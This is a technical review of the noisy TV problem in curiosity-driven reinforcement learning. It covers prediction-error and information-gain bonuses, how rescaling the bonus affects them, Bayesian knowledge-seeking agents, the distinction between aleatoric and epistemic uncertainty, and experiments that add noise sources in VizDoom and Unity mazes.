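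Hou and colleagues describe the noisy TV problem by writing the next observation as a deterministic part plus unlearnable noise that is independent of the environment's dynamics. If the noise has the same variance everywhere, the formula describes a poor camera, which does not trap the agent. It describes a television only if the variance depends on where the agent is (for passive noise) or on what it does (for action-triggered noise).

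Equal noise can still cause problems. If the agent can die and the designer counts no bonuses after its death, a constant positive bonus rewards it for staying alive. This would seriously confound Burda and colleagues' large-scale study because, as they note, giving +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in some Atari games. They therefore let the discounted sum continue past the end of an episode, so that death is just another transition. Surprisal can be negative for continuous quantities, and it then penalizes the agent for staying alive. Achiam and Sastry shift their bonuses to keep the average from falling below zero in environments where the agent can die. Equal noise may also slow learning, since a forward model needs more data to find an average in noisy observations and the policy has to learn from bonuses that fluctuate more.

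For noise to trap the agent, the agent must also be able to stay with it or return to it quickly. If the agent can flip the coin only once every 100 steps, the discounted value of its noise floor drops from 25 to about 0.4, which is less than a single visit to a new place can be worth. A screen that shows static once and then goes dark distracts the agent only briefly. The television and the random display on the alarm machine that Viteri and colleagues describe can trap the agent because it can watch them at every step.

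Some bonuses avoid the trap because no place can supply them indefinitely. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, study bonuses of the form

rⁱ = γφ(new history) − φ(old history)

where φ, the potential, gives a score to everything the agent has experienced so far. In the discounted sum, each score after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. If φ is bounded, the total over an unlimited future is just −φ of the starting history, whatever the agent does. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if the potential is also one that only increases, the agent cannot converge on a policy that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the real one. A prediction-error bonus has no such cancellation. Every flip of the coin adds another 0.25 on average, and nothing later takes it away.

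For the bonus to persist, the features must also preserve the noise. The relevant variance is that of φ(xₜ₊₁), the list of numbers that the model predicts, not that of the raw image. Here φ is the feature network, not the potential. If the features ignore the television, its noise floor is zero even when the screen is full of static. Inverse-dynamics features are a common way to attempt this. A network learns them by predicting which action the agent took between two observations, so training does little to make it represent anything that the action does not affect. This can remove noise that the agent does not control. But if an action changes the channel, the picture helps to identify the action, and Aubret and colleagues report that such features remain sensitive to randomness that an action produces.

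### What happens when designers rescale the bonus

Burda and colleagues explain in the random network distillation paper that prediction errors vary greatly in size between environments and during training, which makes it hard to find settings that work everywhere. They therefore divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, which are the discounted sums of bonuses. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) divides by a moving estimate of the standard deviation of the bonuses themselves. Some rescaling seems necessary in practice. *RLeXplore* (2024) compared several types of intrinsic reward with and without rescaling, and found that agents failed to explore without it for almost all of them.

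Dividing every bonus by the same number does not change which place gives the largest bonus, but it does change how the bonuses compare with the task's own reward, and this effect grows as the model learns. Suppose an agent spends 10 of every 100 steps in front of static, where the bonus is always 1. Early in training, it spends another 45 steps in places that the model predicts badly, where the bonus is 20, and 45 in places with no bonus. The standard deviation over all 100 steps is about 9.9, so dividing by it reduces the static's bonus to 0.10. Once the model has learned everything except the static, the other 90 steps give no bonus, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the static's bonus after division is 3.3.

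The television has not changed, but the bonus for watching it is now 33 times as large. If the weight β is 1, a task reward of 1 was at first ten times the bonus for one step in front of the static, and it is now less than a third of that bonus.

Dividing the bonuses by their standard deviation also means that a barely visible flicker can earn as large a bonus as bright static. If the random pixels vary half as much, their squared errors fall to a quarter. Once noise is the only source of the bonuses, their standard deviation falls to a quarter too, so the division gives the same result.

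How soon this happens depends on how long the large errors from early training affect the running estimate. In *BYOL-Explore*, each new batch has a weight of 1% in the averages, so the old errors fade over a few hundred batches. The method also adds 10⁻⁸ to the variance before taking the square root, which stops the divisor from falling below 0.0001. Some limit is necessary because the standard deviation can be zero. For example, a model that always predicts 0.5 for a fair 0/1 coin makes a squared error of exactly 0.25 on every flip. If the agent only watched the coin, the standard deviation would be zero and the normalised bonus would reach 0.25 / 0.0001 = 2,500. This is an extreme case, because real errors fluctuate.

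Achiam and Sastry instead divide the bonus by the size of the average bonus, but only when that size is above 1, so the rule never enlarges a small bonus. The contribution from noise can still grow as the agent learns. If the average bonus consists of 9 from learnable errors and 1 from noise, the rule divides everything by 10, and the noise contributes 0.1. When the learnable errors are gone, the average is 1, so the rule no longer reduces the bonus and the noise contributes 1.

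*RLeXplore* found that in Super Mario Bros., min-max normalisation was more robust than the usual division. This method maps the smallest bonus to 0 and the largest to 1, which removes any noise floor that all places share. But where the floors differ, the noisiest place receives the maximum bonus of 1 after the model has learned everything it can, however weak the noise there is.

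## Bayesian agents that seek surprise or information

The part of surprisal worth rewarding is the divergence between the agent's model and the true probabilities. An agent that does not know those probabilities cannot compute this divergence, but a Bayesian agent can compute how large it expects the divergence to be, because it assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. Theorists have studied idealised Bayesian agents that act only to learn, and have shown when surprise is a good substitute for information and when it is not.

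This work began with Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). Orseau started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI maximises rewards that a "teacher" has to define. Orseau dropped the teacher and gave the agent the single goal of exploring its world completely.

### The mixture and the three utilities

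Write ν for a candidate environment and w(ν) for the probability, or weight, that the agent currently gives it. The weights before any experience are the prior. Each candidate gives its own probability ν(e) to the next observation e, and the agent predicts with their weighted average, called the mixture:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

These probabilities also depend on the action and everything so far, which the formula omits. After seeing e, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). The weight increases if the candidate gave e a higher probability than the average, ξ(e), and drops to zero if the candidate gave e zero probability.

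Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis with accompanying software, compares three utilities, which take the place of the reward:

- The Shannon utility is −log ξ(e), the surprisal of the observation under the mixture.
- The Square utility is −ξ(e). It also favours improbable observations, but it always lies between −1 and 0.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) utility is the information gain, measured as the entropy of the weights before e minus their entropy after e.

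The Shannon and Square agents differ mainly over rare events. An observation with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits, and one in a million about 20 bits, so the Shannon agent values the rarer one twice as much. For the Square agent, the two are worth −0.001 and −0.000001, which is almost no difference. Both agents are called entropy-seeking because their average utility is a form of entropy. The KL agent is information-seeking, and its expected utility is

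Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ)

This is the divergence of the mixture from each candidate, averaged over the agent's beliefs about which candidate is true. It does not include the candidates' own entropy.

The Shannon agent resembles the prediction-error bonus that Schmidhuber rejected in 1991. His replacement, the reward for learning progress, is closer to the KL utility, so Aslanides is only half right to liken the Shannon agent to Schmidhuber's curiosity of that year.

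### Surprise without randomness

In a deterministic environment, surprise and information are nearly the same. Suppose an agent in a maze considers eight maps equally likely, so the entropy of its beliefs is 3 bits. Each map predicts with certainty what the agent will see after every move. Two of the maps have a wall to the north, so the agent gives a wall there a probability of 1/4. If it looks north and sees a wall, the surprisal is 2 bits. The observation rules out six maps, so the entropy falls from 3 bits to 1, and the information gain is also 2 bits.

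With unequal weights, the two quantities can differ for a single observation, but their averages still agree. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) notes that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking objectives coincide when every candidate is deterministic. An observation can then be improbable only because the agent doesn't know which candidate is true.

If the candidate environments can be random, ξ(e) can be low because of the agent's uncertainty or because of noise. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) labels both in the formula for the mixture, where the weights w(ν) express the uncertainty and the probabilities ν(e) express the noise. The Shannon and Square utilities depend only on ξ(e), so neither can distinguish a fact the agent has yet to learn from a coin toss.

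### A fair coin or an always-heads coin

Suppose an agent has a coin that is either fair or always lands heads, and it gives each possibility a probability of one half. The agent then gives heads a probability of 0.75, and the expected surprisal of the first flip is 0.811 bits. Noise accounts for 0.5 bits of this on average, because a flip has an entropy of 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 if it is not. The remaining 0.311 bits are the expected information gain about which coin it is.

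The actual result can differ a lot from these averages. Tails has a surprisal of 2 bits and proves that the coin is fair, an information gain of 1 bit. Heads has a surprisal of 0.415 bits and lowers the probability that the coin is fair from 1/2 to 1/3, a gain of 0.082 bits. The table shows what the agent expects from the next flip after various results.

| Results so far | Probability that the coin is fair | Expected surprisal | Part from noise | Expected information gain |
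|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0.811 bits | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| 1 head | 1/3 | 0.650 bits | 0.333 | 0.317 |
| 3 heads | 1/9 | 0.310 bits | 0.111 | 0.198 |
| 10 heads | 1/1,025 | 0.006 bits | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| At least 1 tail | 1 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

If the coin always lands heads, both utilities shrink toward zero and the agent loses interest with either one. If the coin is fair, a tail soon appears. After that, a Shannon agent receives 1 bit for every flip, while a KL agent receives nothing. After 1,000 flips with at least one tail, the total surprisal is exactly 1,001 bits, only 1 of which is information the agent has gained about the coin.

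The KL agent flips the coin at first, as it should, because it learns something from the flips. It can even expect to learn slightly more from the second flip than from the first, as the table shows. Unlike the Shannon agent, it eventually stops flipping.

### Why information gain runs out

Over a series of observations, the intermediate entropies cancel, much as the potentials do in the bonuses that Lidayan and colleagues study, so the total information gain is

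Ent(prior) − Ent(latest weights)

Entropy over a list of candidates cannot be negative, so the total never exceeds the entropy of the prior. The limit is 1 bit in the coin example and 3 bits in the maze with eight maps, however long the agent runs. Discounting does not raise the limit.

A single observation can still have a negative gain. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and gives a 10% chance to the coin landing tails nine times in ten. Seeing a tail makes the two possibilities equally likely, so the entropy of the agent's beliefs rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit and its reward is −0.53 bits. The average gain over heads and tails is still positive, and later flips will make up for the loss.

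The total surprisal has such a limit only in deterministic environments. If the true environment is deterministic and has prior weight w, the true candidate predicts every observation with certainty, so the mixture gives the whole sequence a probability of at least w. The total surprisal is therefore at most −log w, or 3 bits for the maze. In a random environment, the expected total is at most −log w plus the total entropy of the observations, which grows for as long as the agent keeps watching.

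The bound on information gain requires a prior with finite entropy. Leike points out that without one, the total gain over an unlimited future may not converge unless the agent discounts the future. For example, if an agent considers every bias of a coin between 0 and 1 equally likely, it can always learn another decimal place of the bias, so its total information gain has no upper limit. But the total grows very slowly, because after n flips the next one adds roughly 0.72/n bits. The million flips after the hundredth add fewer than 7 bits of information, but about a million bits of surprisal if the coin is fair.

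### What the theorems prove

Orseau proved in 2011 that his entropy-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for certain ways of choosing how far ahead it plans, meaning that, with probability 1, the value of what the agent does converges to the best value it could achieve. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), also contains this result. Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that the guarantee holds in all deterministic computable environments, but that in random environments noise distracts the agent from finding out which environment it is in.

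The theorem measures value by the agent's own utility, so a Shannon agent that watches static forever may be doing as well as it can by that measure. The guarantee is useful in deterministic environments because surprisal and information agree there, and an agent that has no surprises left to find has also learned what it can.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter extended the theory to random environments in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) by switching to the KL utility. Their agent works with any countable list of candidate environments and any prior over them. They show that it does not treat noise as information and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. They also prove that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI does not achieve. Leike explains that a reward-seeking Bayesian agent such as AIXI learns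 the value of its own policy but may never discover that an action it avoids would have been better.

These results concern the long run and don't show how soon an agent will finish exploring. Asymptotic optimality is also weaker than it sounds because, as Aslanides notes, every policy counts as optimal once an agent has fallen into a trap where nothing it does matters. A KL agent's uncertainty also need not reach zero. The agent may be unable to rule out the hypothesis that emeralds are green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards, because whenever that date passes, a version with a later date still fits the evidence.

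Even without ordinary noise, the entropy-seeking agent can go wrong if its probabilities do not add up to 1. The prior that AIXI uses has this defect because it leaves some probability for the environment ending without another observation. Leike and Hutter give an example with two candidate environments and two actions, which we can call pressing a red button and pressing a blue button. Red has a 0.1 probability of showing a digit, which is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Blue has a 0.5 probability of showing 0 in both environments. If no digit appears, the environment ends. Only red can reveal which environment is real, yet the entropy formula gives 0.43 for red and 0.5 for blue, so the agent presses blue and learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the problem, because red is then worth 1 bit and blue is worth 0.

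Because information gain runs out, an agent can also use it to decide when to stop exploring. Leike describes BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that normally pursues the task's reward. It explores for a while when the information it could gain exceeds a threshold that falls slowly towards zero. If the rule used surprisal instead, an agent beside a noisy screen would never return to its task, because the expected surprisal would stay above the threshold.

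### The "Hooked on noise" demonstration

Aslanides built small simulated worlds in which all three agents could run, and he and his colleagues published a survey of the results in 2017. The standard world is a maze on a 10 by 10 grid of tiles. One tile holds a dispenser, which gives a reward with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. The agents differ only in their utility functions, and all of them plan six steps ahead by simulating possible futures.

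In the "Hooked on noise" demonstration, Aslanides put a noise-producing tile next to the agent's starting position. At every step, the tile produces a random signal from a set so large that each signal is less probable than anything the agent expects to find elsewhere. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the KL agent explored the maze normally.

The result was almost inevitable because Aslanides chose the number of signals to produce it. If there were 1,024 signals, each step at the tile would have a surprisal of 10 bits, whereas finding the dispenser among 100 tiles is worth less than 7 bits in total. The demonstration confirms that agents that plan only approximately also fall into the trap, and that changing the utility is enough to avoid it. It can't show how often noise this attractive would occur in environments that weren't designed as traps.

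Aslanides explains that the KL agent ignored the tile because watching it did not change the entropy of its beliefs. For that to be true from the start, the agent's candidates must already have agreed on how the noise behaves, which also gave it an advantage. An agent that had to find out whether the signals followed a pattern would have had a reason to watch them for a while.

Another of Aslanides's experiments is more informative because it uses the ordinary maze with no added noise source, so only the dispenser is random. In one version, the agents started out knowing the map and were unsure only where the dispenser was. In the other, they had to learn about each tile separately. The table gives the average share of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation over 50 runs.

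| Agent | Map known | Each tile learned separately |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 77% (± 21) | 99% (± 1) |
| Square | 66% (± 27) | 87% (± 8) |
| Shannon | 66% (± 30) | 73% (± 10) |

An agent that knows the map has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. The entropy-seeking agents then stay on the dispenser tile, where each step still yields 0.811 bits of surprisal on average. The KL agent then values all actions equally, so it wanders at random and happens to visit more tiles. Its lead of 11 percentage points is therefore partly luck, and the figure is not very precise because results vary so much between runs.

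The results for separately learned tiles are better evidence. Finding the dispenser reveals nothing about the other tiles, so the KL agent keeps exploring deliberately and visits nearly all of them. It leads the Square agent by about 12 points, with little variation. It leads the Shannon agent by more, but noise may not fully explain that gap. The planning method requires a range of possible utilities, and surprisal has no maximum, so Aslanides had to choose a maximum arbitrarily. He suspects that this made the Shannon agent plan badly.

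With the map known, the two entropy-seeking agents also collected more reward than a Bayesian agent that had the same prior and tried to maximise reward. All the noise and all the reward came from the dispenser, so the entropy-seeking agents had an incentive to stay there, but in theory the reward-seeking agent should do at least as well. Aslanides gave its planner more simulations and got a similar result. He thought a programming error was unlikely but could not explain the difference, so the smaller gaps between agents in these experiments should be treated with some caution.

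### What the ideal agents require

Nobody could run the agents in the theorems as programs. Leike and Hutter studied how far from computable these agents are when the agents consider all computable environments and plan over a finite period. For almost optimal policies, a program exists whose answers eventually become correct, but nobody can tell when this has happened. For exactly optimal policies, Leike and Hutter's construction also needs an oracle for the halting problem, a device that can decide whether any program will ever stop. Leike and Hutter expect that no better result is possible.

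Shorter lists of candidates make the agents computable, but they still need a lot of computation. The KL agent must calculate the entropy of its weights at each step of every future it simulates, so its planning time grows with the square of the number of candidates. A 10 by 10 maze with a known map has 100 candidates, one for each possible location of the dispenser. If the agent does not know the map, even a 6 by 6 grid with two types of tile has about 70 billion. Aslanides avoided listing every map by treating the tiles as independent, which works for a maze but is not a general solution. He and his colleagues describe these agents as models of rational behaviour that are not meant to be practical.

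The guarantees also assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, an agent that considers only a fair coin and an always-heads coin becomes certain that the coin is fair as soon as it sees a tail. It then expects to learn nothing more from the coin, although its predictions are still wrong.

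## Events that are unpredictable only to a particular model

An agent that wrongly models the nine-in-ten coin as fair has a surprisal of 1 bit per flip and attributes all of it to chance. A model with the correct bias would average only 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits arise because the agent's candidate models don't include the true one, and more flips will not remove them. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict even a fair toss better than chance.

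Whether prediction error is irreducible usually depends on the predictor and the information it receives, as well as the world. An agent with a prediction-error bonus can therefore get stuck on anything its model never learns to predict, whether or not it is random.

### One lamp and four causes of error

Burda and colleagues' random network distillation paper lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, misspecification (missing information or capacity) and failed optimisation. A single lamp can illustrate all four. Suppose a room has two switches, each equally likely to be up or down when the agent arrives. The lamp is on exactly when the switches differ, and the forward model has to predict 1 for on and 0 for off.

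A model that receives the positions of both switches and stores a separate prediction for each of the four combinations initially predicts 0.5 for each, which gives a squared error of 0.25. After it has observed every combination, its error is zero. Small changes to the lamp or the model can keep the error at 0.25 indefinitely.

| Situation | Cause of the error | Error after long training | What would remove it |
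|---|---|---|---|
| The model receives both switches and stores all four cases | Too little data | 0 | More visits (already enough) |
| The lamp lights at random, whatever the switches do | Randomness | 0.25 | Nothing |
| The model receives only one switch | Missing information | 0.25 | Another input |
| The model can only add up a fixed contribution from each switch | Too little capacity | 0.25 | A richer model |
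| A large enough network gets stuck predicting 0.5 | Failed optimisation | 0.25 | Better training |

The additive model fails because raising a switch turns the lamp on in half the cases and off in the other half, so the best fixed contribution for each switch is zero.

The bonus reliably fades with experience only when it comes from too little data. Randomness and misspecification sustain the bonus for as long as the model stays the same, and failed optimisation sustains it unless further training fixes the problem. The agent can't use its errors to tell these cases apart, because they are 0.25 every time. Random network distillation avoids randomness and misspecification in its prediction task by using a fixed target that the predictor can copy, but optimisation can still fail.

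### Moving error from one kind to the other

Giving the one-switch model the second switch as an input does not reduce its error immediately, because the model hasn't yet learned what that switch does. But the error is now epistemic, and a few more visits will remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the same change with two classes of data that overlap when described by one feature and separate when described by two. They add that extra inputs make a model harder to fit, so it needs more data. With twenty switches, for example, a model that stored every combination separately would have over a million cases to learn.

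A single observation can also turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with an example that fits the lamp. Suppose the agent has to predict the position of the second switch and cannot see either switch. Knowing the position of the first would not help, so relative to that hidden fact the full bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. Then the agent sees that the lamp is on, so it knows that the switches differ. It still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the second switch, but all of it is now epistemic, because seeing the first switch would reveal the position of the second.

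### Pictures that stay the same and pictures that change

Bhaskara and Wang built a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells each show a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, and the other half show 200 new random pixels at every visit. For an untrained model, both kinds of picture have a surprisal of 200 bits. Once the model has memorised a fixed picture, that picture's surprisal is zero. The random pictures still have a surprisal of 200 bits, which corresponds to an error of about 7.07 in the unsquared distance that Bhaskara and Wang use.

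A fixed picture may be just as irregular as one that is repeatedly redrawn. If coin flips set every pixel in both, the only difference would be that the flips for the fixed picture happened once, before the agent arrived.

A model can memorise the fixed pictures only if it has enough capacity. In this grid, neighbouring patterns are shifted copies of each other, so a model needs to store only one pattern of 200 pixels and a rule for the shifts. If the 450 patterns were unrelated, it would have to store 90,000 pixels, and a model too small for that would keep making errors.

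The model also needs the right input. Bhaskara and Wang's model receives the row and column of the cell. Without any information about its position, even a model that had memorised every pattern could not reliably predict which one would appear next. A pattern of 200 pixels has at most 200 different shifts, so up to 7.6 of the 200 bits would remain unpredictable.

### Calculations that look random

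A pseudo-random number generator is a fixed calculation whose results look random. A simple type, the linear congruential generator, multiplies the last number by a constant, adds a second constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third number, the modulus. If the multiplier is 5, the added constant is 3 and the modulus is 16, a generator that starts at 7 produces 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on, and goes through all 16 possible numbers before repeating.

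A model that only counts how often each number appears will assign them all equal probability, so its surprisal stays at 4 bits, but a model that receives the previous number as input can memorise the whole cycle in one pass. Practical generators have much longer cycles and often output only part of their internal state. Simulated static usually comes from such a generator, so a model with access to the generator's algorithm and state could predict every pixel. An ordinary forward model doesn't have the state and cannot infer it, so it predicts the static no better than it would predict true random noise.

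Some of these sequences are easier to predict than they look. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on sequences from linear congruential generators. The transformers could continue sequences whose multiplier and added constant were not in the training data, with a modulus of up to 2³² (about 4.3 billion). When the modulus was also absent from the training data, they succeeded with moduli up to 65,536.

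In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers on permuted congruential generators, which scramble the bits of a hidden number and discard some of them. The transformers could predict the output even when the generator revealed only one bit at a time. They used up to 50 million parameters and 5 billion tokens of data, so a small forward model would probably have treated the same bits as random. Cryptographic generators are a harder case because their designers intend them to defeat every practical predictor.

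*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines learnable structure and unpredictable content relative to an observer's computing power. It classes the output of pseudo-random generators and chaotic systems as unpredictable to an observer with limited computation.

### A card lying face down

Suppose a face-down card, equally likely to be red or black, lies next to a fair coin. The card's colour is already fixed, and an agent can remove its one bit of uncertainty about the colour by looking at the card once. However many times it flips the coin, it learns nothing about the card.

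Young uses a formal version of this case to prove that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the usual way of measuring it. The measure is how much information a hidden fact would give about the outcome, so the whole bit counts as epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is defined as uncertainty that shrinks with more training data, and more data from the coin never reduces this bit. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove.

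Reading the card can also involve noise. If poor light makes the agent misread the colour one time in ten, its first reading has 1 bit of uncertainty, of which 0.47 bits come from possible misreading and 0.53 from not knowing the colour. By Young's bounds, ten looks reduce the 0.53 bits to less than 0.01. But if the agent looks at the card on only one step in 10,000, it needs roughly 10,000 times as many steps to learn the same amount.

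A reinforcement-learning agent can choose to uncover a hidden fact, but that fact may matter somewhere other than where the agent finds it. Suppose someone puts out a new card every morning with a code that determines which lamps will light in the next room. An agent that visits only the lamps will find them as unpredictable as random noise, however long it watches. If it reads the card first and its model can store the code, it can predict every lamp. The lowest prediction error the agent can reach at the lamps therefore depends on whether it has already read the card.

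### Rewarding what the learner can still learn

A pseudo-random screen traps an agent with a small model just as a truly random one does, even if the error is classed as epistemic because a larger model could remove it. This is the main argument for basing the bonus on the error that the present learner can still reduce. Bhaskara and Wang use it to defend their own bonus, which subtracts an estimate of the final error, including error due to the model's limitations. They argue that this directs the agent to what it can learn in practice and uses its limited capacity efficiently.

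The objection to rewarding learning progress is that the agent will abandon material that is hard but learnable. Suppose the error on a complicated code stays at 0.25 for a thousand visits, then drops to zero when the model finds the rule. The agent gets no reward during those thousand visits. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, even an agent that knew the drop was coming would value it at only about 0.00001 at the start. A plain error bonus gives 0.25 at every visit, so it would keep the agent there until the model learned the code. It would also keep the agent watching static forever, and after 500 visits the recorded errors for the code and the static could be identical.

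Young similarly warns that a flat curve of estimated epistemic uncertainty does not prove that more data is useless, because a slow decline can also look flat. If the agent wrongly decides that a place is unlearnable, it stops collecting the data that might correct the mistake.

What a model can learn also changes as it trains. Tao and Barkeshli found that what their networks learned from generators with small moduli could transfer to larger ones. This supports starting with easy material, as Schmidhuber wanted in 1991, but an agent also should not assume that what its model cannot learn now will stay unlearnable. It seems sensible for the agent to return occasionally to places the model could not learn before, especially after the model gains a new input or more capacity.

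### The dispute over the two categories

Hüllermeier and Waegeman's account is still the standard one. They treat both a lack of data and a poor choice of model class as sources of epistemic uncertainty. They argue that the second source largely disappears for flexible models such as deep neural networks, although these may still need a lot of data. They accept that the division between epistemic and aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty depends on the inputs, the possible outcomes, the model class and the process that generates the data.

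Some critics think this qualification does not go far enough. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that popular definitions of aleatoric uncertainty contradict one another. Some researchers define it as what the best model in the chosen class cannot remove, so they would call the additive model's error on the lamp aleatoric. Others would allow a richer model and call the same error epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that calling it aleatoric could discourage people from looking for better models or more data.

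Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can conflict in a similar way. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent has no idea which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if that means disagreement between the remaining candidates, but close to its minimum if it means the number of candidates left. Disagreement seems the better guide for exploration, because one flip gives a full bit of information. A flip of a coin whose bias could equally well be anything gives only 0.28 bits on average, even though many more candidates remain.

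Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers want to discuss. They define an agent's uncertainty in a decision as the loss it expects from its best available choice. This is the variance if the loss is squared error and the entropy if the loss is surprisal. The amount of uncertainty that further data can remove depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. Since nobody has infinite data, they recommend estimating how much uncertainty a finite number of new observations would remove.

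None of these three works proposes an exploration bonus, so what they imply for one is partly inference. Under the standard account, designers would still reward epistemic uncertainty, but they would estimate it better and give the model enough inputs and capacity. Under Bickford Smith and colleagues' approach, they would instead reward the expected fall in uncertainty over a stated number of observations. The code that takes a thousand visits to learn would then earn nothing with a horizon of 100 visits and 0.25 with a horizon of 2,000. Static would earn only a small reward, for what little a model can learn about its averages.

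This is probably the more useful version for exploration, because the designer has to explicitly decide how long the agent should persist with hard material. But the agent then has to predict its own learning, and Bickford Smith and colleagues expect such estimates to get worse as the horizon grows. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third category for uncertainty about whether the variables and model class are adequate. The agent with the nine-in-ten coin needed to account for this uncertainty, but neither a standard epistemic bonus nor an estimate based on its own candidates would have captured it.

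Changing the definition does not guarantee a good measurement. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so a bonus based on estimated epistemic uncertainty could still reward noise.

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can also be too low. Young used the disagreement among groups of eight small networks to estimate epistemic uncertainty in a version of the card problem with 10% misreadings. The true value was 0.53 bits throughout, but the estimate fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005 bits as training continued. All the networks had learned to give the best forecast, fifty-fifty, so they agreed. An agent rewarded for their disagreement would have had almost no incentive to turn the card over.

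## Experiments that add noise on purpose

A screen showing random noise may trap one agent but not another, depending on the curiosity bonus, the prediction model and the model's inputs. To test a particular agent, researchers add a source of randomness to a task it can already solve and train it again. If nothing else changes and the agent does worse, the noise is the cause.

This comparison does not show how the noise harms the agent's performance. Random pictures can attract the agent, but they can also block its view, waste its time or make its networks harder to train. Recording where the agent spends its time helps to separate these effects. Training an agent without a curiosity bonus on the same noisy task also helps, because that agent has no incentive to seek the noise, so the noise can harm its performance only in the other ways.

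### Noise in one place and noise on demand

Suppose one room of a nine-room maze contains a screen of static, which is passive noise. An agent that starts in another room may never find the screen, and if it finds the screen and leaves, it has to walk back to see it again.

Now suppose the agent can call up a random picture with one of its five actions. An untrained agent that chooses at random will take that action about once every five steps, so it discovers this action-triggered noise almost immediately. If the picture fills its whole view, the noise is also equally available in every room, so at each step toward a new place the agent could collect the noise bonus instead.

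The difference also matters for inverse-dynamics features, which should drop passive noise but may keep noise that an action sets off.

### Static over part of the image

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tested inverse-dynamics features with passive noise. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) gives the agent a bonus for errors in predicting these features. They wanted the features to represent things the agent controls and things it can't control but is affected by, such as another driver's car, and to leave out everything else, such as leaves moving in the wind.

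The agent had to find a vest in a nine-room map in VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. It received a reward of 1 for the vest and nothing otherwise. The shortest route from the farthest room took about 350 steps, and an episode ended when the agent found the vest or after 2,100 steps. The agent saw a grey image of 42 by 42 pixels. For the noise test, Pathak and colleagues filled a fixed region covering 40% of the image with white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features coped with the noise.

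This supports their claim that the features filter out noise unrelated to the agent's actions. It is weaker evidence about the noisy TV problem, because the static covered the same part of the image wherever the agent went, so it gave the agent no reason to prefer one room to another.

If the features had kept the static, it could still have hurt performance in this task, because finding the vest ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant bonus of c per step adds up to about 100c over a long episode. If the bonuses stop when the episode ends, any c above 0.01 gives the agent more total reward for avoiding the vest than for taking it and collecting its reward of 1.

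Pathak and colleagues wrote that their agent would receive no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states. That claim was too broad, because they had argued only that the features ignore anything the agent's actions don't influence.

### A television with a remote control

In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues built the thought experiment in a three-dimensional maze made with the Unity game engine. The agent started in the first of nine rooms and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the ninth, the farthest away. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents that learned only from the task's reward never found the goal. Agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time, so the task met the first requirement for a noise test.

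Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent a fifth action, which switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-dynamics features and random features, which come from a randomly initialised network that is never trained.

Random features are not designed to filter anything out, so they can easily preserve differences between channels. The failure of inverse-dynamics features is more interesting. To recognise that the agent changed the channel, the network has to notice that the picture is different. It encodes the two observations separately, so one way to detect the change is to encode which picture is on the screen each time and compare them. The forward model then has to predict the next picture, which it cannot do. (Each observation contained four successive frames, so the network could in principle have recorded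 only that the picture had just changed, which is predictable from the action. The result suggests that the features did not filter the pictures out this neatly.)

Pathak, who helped design the method, also co-authored this study. The failure it reports deserves some extra weight because he had no obvious reason to make the method look bad.

Burda and colleagues note that in sufficiently long runs, the agents sometimes learned to collect the task's reward consistently despite the television. A likely explanation is that an agent occasionally wanders to the goal and the reward it finds there draws it back. The results therefore show a long delay more clearly than a permanent trap. Because they measure success at the goal, they also don't rule out that an agent watched television for a while in every episode before getting there.

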